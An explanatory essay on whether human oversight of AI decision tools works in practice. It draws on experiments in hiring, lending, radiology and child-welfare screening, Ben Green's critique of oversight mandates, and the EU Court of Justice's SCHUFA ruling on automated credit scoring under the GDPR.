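The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has run one of the largest experiments on this question, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first had more than 500 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its data and favored men and Germans, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

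Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of these, 460 had no software, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both versions equally, so the warning made no measurable difference. They didn't follow either version closely. Even when the software recommended an applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Yet the generic version made them less likely to choose Italians. Without software, they had slightly favored women, choosing them in roughly 54 percent of otherwise similar pairs. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human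 Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic version turned this into a bias against women, although the effect is weaker in the longer report's detailed results.

Frequent overrides are not proof of good oversight. The professionals rejected nearly half of the strongest recommendations, which might have impressed a regulator who saw only the logs. But their choices were no better with the software than without it, and without it they did no better than chance. Lenders using the generic version earned about 110 points on average and would have earned 120 by always following it, though this comparison is biased in the software's favor because it had learned from the same applicants it was judging.

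The professionals' own accounts of how they decided were also of little use, because those who reported relying on the software were no more likely to have followed it. A reviewer's signed statement that they exercised independent judgment is therefore weak evidence, even if the reviewer is honest. In interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software.

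In other experiments, people followed AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen résumés with help from simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or the AI was unbiased. When the AI favored one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90 percent of the time. The résumés were of similar quality, so participants had little reason to resist the recommendation. The professionals in the European study had money at stake and preferences of their own, which may explain part of the difference.

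Article 26 is right to require competence, because expertise helps people catch an AI system's errors, but even experts miss many of them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

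These effects may also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back toward their old habits. A test of their oversight in the first month would have wrongly predicted how they used the tool in the second year.

### Where oversight helped

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on oversight as either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. One exception is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a risk score for each child. For a time, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores.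 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

In a later study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of the county's decisions. Following the software alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, but the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 percent. This doesn't prove that the staff's decisions were more accurate, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed. But it is good evidence that people can change what a system would have done, and it contradicts the claim in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that there is no evidence that oversight works.

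The staff in Allegheny County had heard what the caller alleged, which the score did not take into account, so they could notice when a low score didn't fit an alarming call. They were also experienced, dealt with real families, and could take a disagreement to a supervisor. In the European experiment, the professionals saw the same few facts about each applicant as the software and never learned whether their choices had been right.

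This advantage may shrink. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. In one of its two studies, participants who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalyzed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that they probably depended on people knowing things the model didn't. As models learn more, an overseer who only reads the output will have less to add, though one who talks to the customer, visits the site or examines the patient may still add a good deal.

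Some problems can't be detected by looking at one case at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that transcribes job interviews less accurately for certain applicants, which leads a second program to evaluate them unfairly. The person handling a single application can ignore the evaluation, while staff who monitor the whole system or check its legal compliance can stop the program altogether. The bank in the loan example could likewise have someone compare refusal rates across groups each week, with the power to suspend the software without asking the loans department. Drawing on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases.

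### Green's objection

A law that requires human oversight may do harm if overseers often fail. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. Green claimed that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimize flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The algorithm then stays in use without anyone examining whether it was suitable, and the blame for its mistakes moves from the agency and the vendor to the employee overseeing it.

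Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards. Providers must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet standards of accuracy, and Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after that. Without a person overseeing the system, those risks would still exist, and nobody would be there to notice a case the designers had not foreseen. Oversight also gives people someone to turn to. According to *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025), one of the main claims made for oversight is that it creates accountability by assigning the task to particular people.

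This reply is a good argument against abolishing oversight, which Green does not propose, but it doesn't address the worry that oversight gives false reassurance. A bank could meet every other requirement and still tell customers that a person checks each decision, when that person has 48 seconds to do it. Assigning the task to someone makes them accountable only if they could have acted differently, a principle reflected in the British finance regime.

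The Act could be read to support Green's most practical demand. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and a regulator could reasonably interpret this as calling for evidence, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The overdue technical standards could require such evidence explicitly. Companies have until December 2027 to run these tests, and some may find that their reviewers catch few of the errors. Those companies would then have to hire more reviewers, give them better information, limit what the software decides or stop using it.

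### When the score is the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. For a long time, a company could hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision.

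In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, identified as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what the score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

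The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when a consumer's score is too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender usually couldn't give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. Each company could then send the applicant to the other, creating an accountability sink.

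The lender's role still matters after the judgment, because the lender refused the loan and has duties of its own. The judgment also left the German court to decide whether national law authorized the scoring, and it did not define "strongly". A high rate of agreement between the score and the lender's decisions would not prove that the lender relied strongly on the score, because a lender that examined every application independently might often reach the same result. A better test would be to take 200 old applications, change only the score, and have the lender's staff decide them again. If the outcome changed in 190 of them, the score effectively determined the decisions, even if staff formally made them.

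By that standard, the software in the Joint Research Centre's experiment decided very little, since the professionals followed even its strongest advice only 55 percent of the time. Some of its bias still carried over into their decisions. The SCHUFA judgment therefore can't cover every harmful influence, and discrimination law has to address the rest.

The case concerned a score from an outside agency, but the same problem arises when a bank employee approves recommendations from the bank's own software. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. They said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. The reviewer with 600 applications would have trouble meeting that test, even if the log were complete.

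The bank might do better to have the reviewer spend six minutes on each of the 80 most doubtful applications and let the software decide the other 520. If those 80 contained half of the 30 wrong recommendations and the reviewer caught four-fifths of them, the reviewer would correct 12 errors instead of six. But the bank would have to admit that 520 decisions were automated, find a legal basis for them and, in most cases, offer applicants a human review on request. A bank that has one person click through all 600 appears to avoid these duties, so the GDPR gave companies a reason to prefer the worse form of oversight. The SCHUFA judgment weakens that reason, because a person's signature no longer guarantees that a decision will legally count as a human one.
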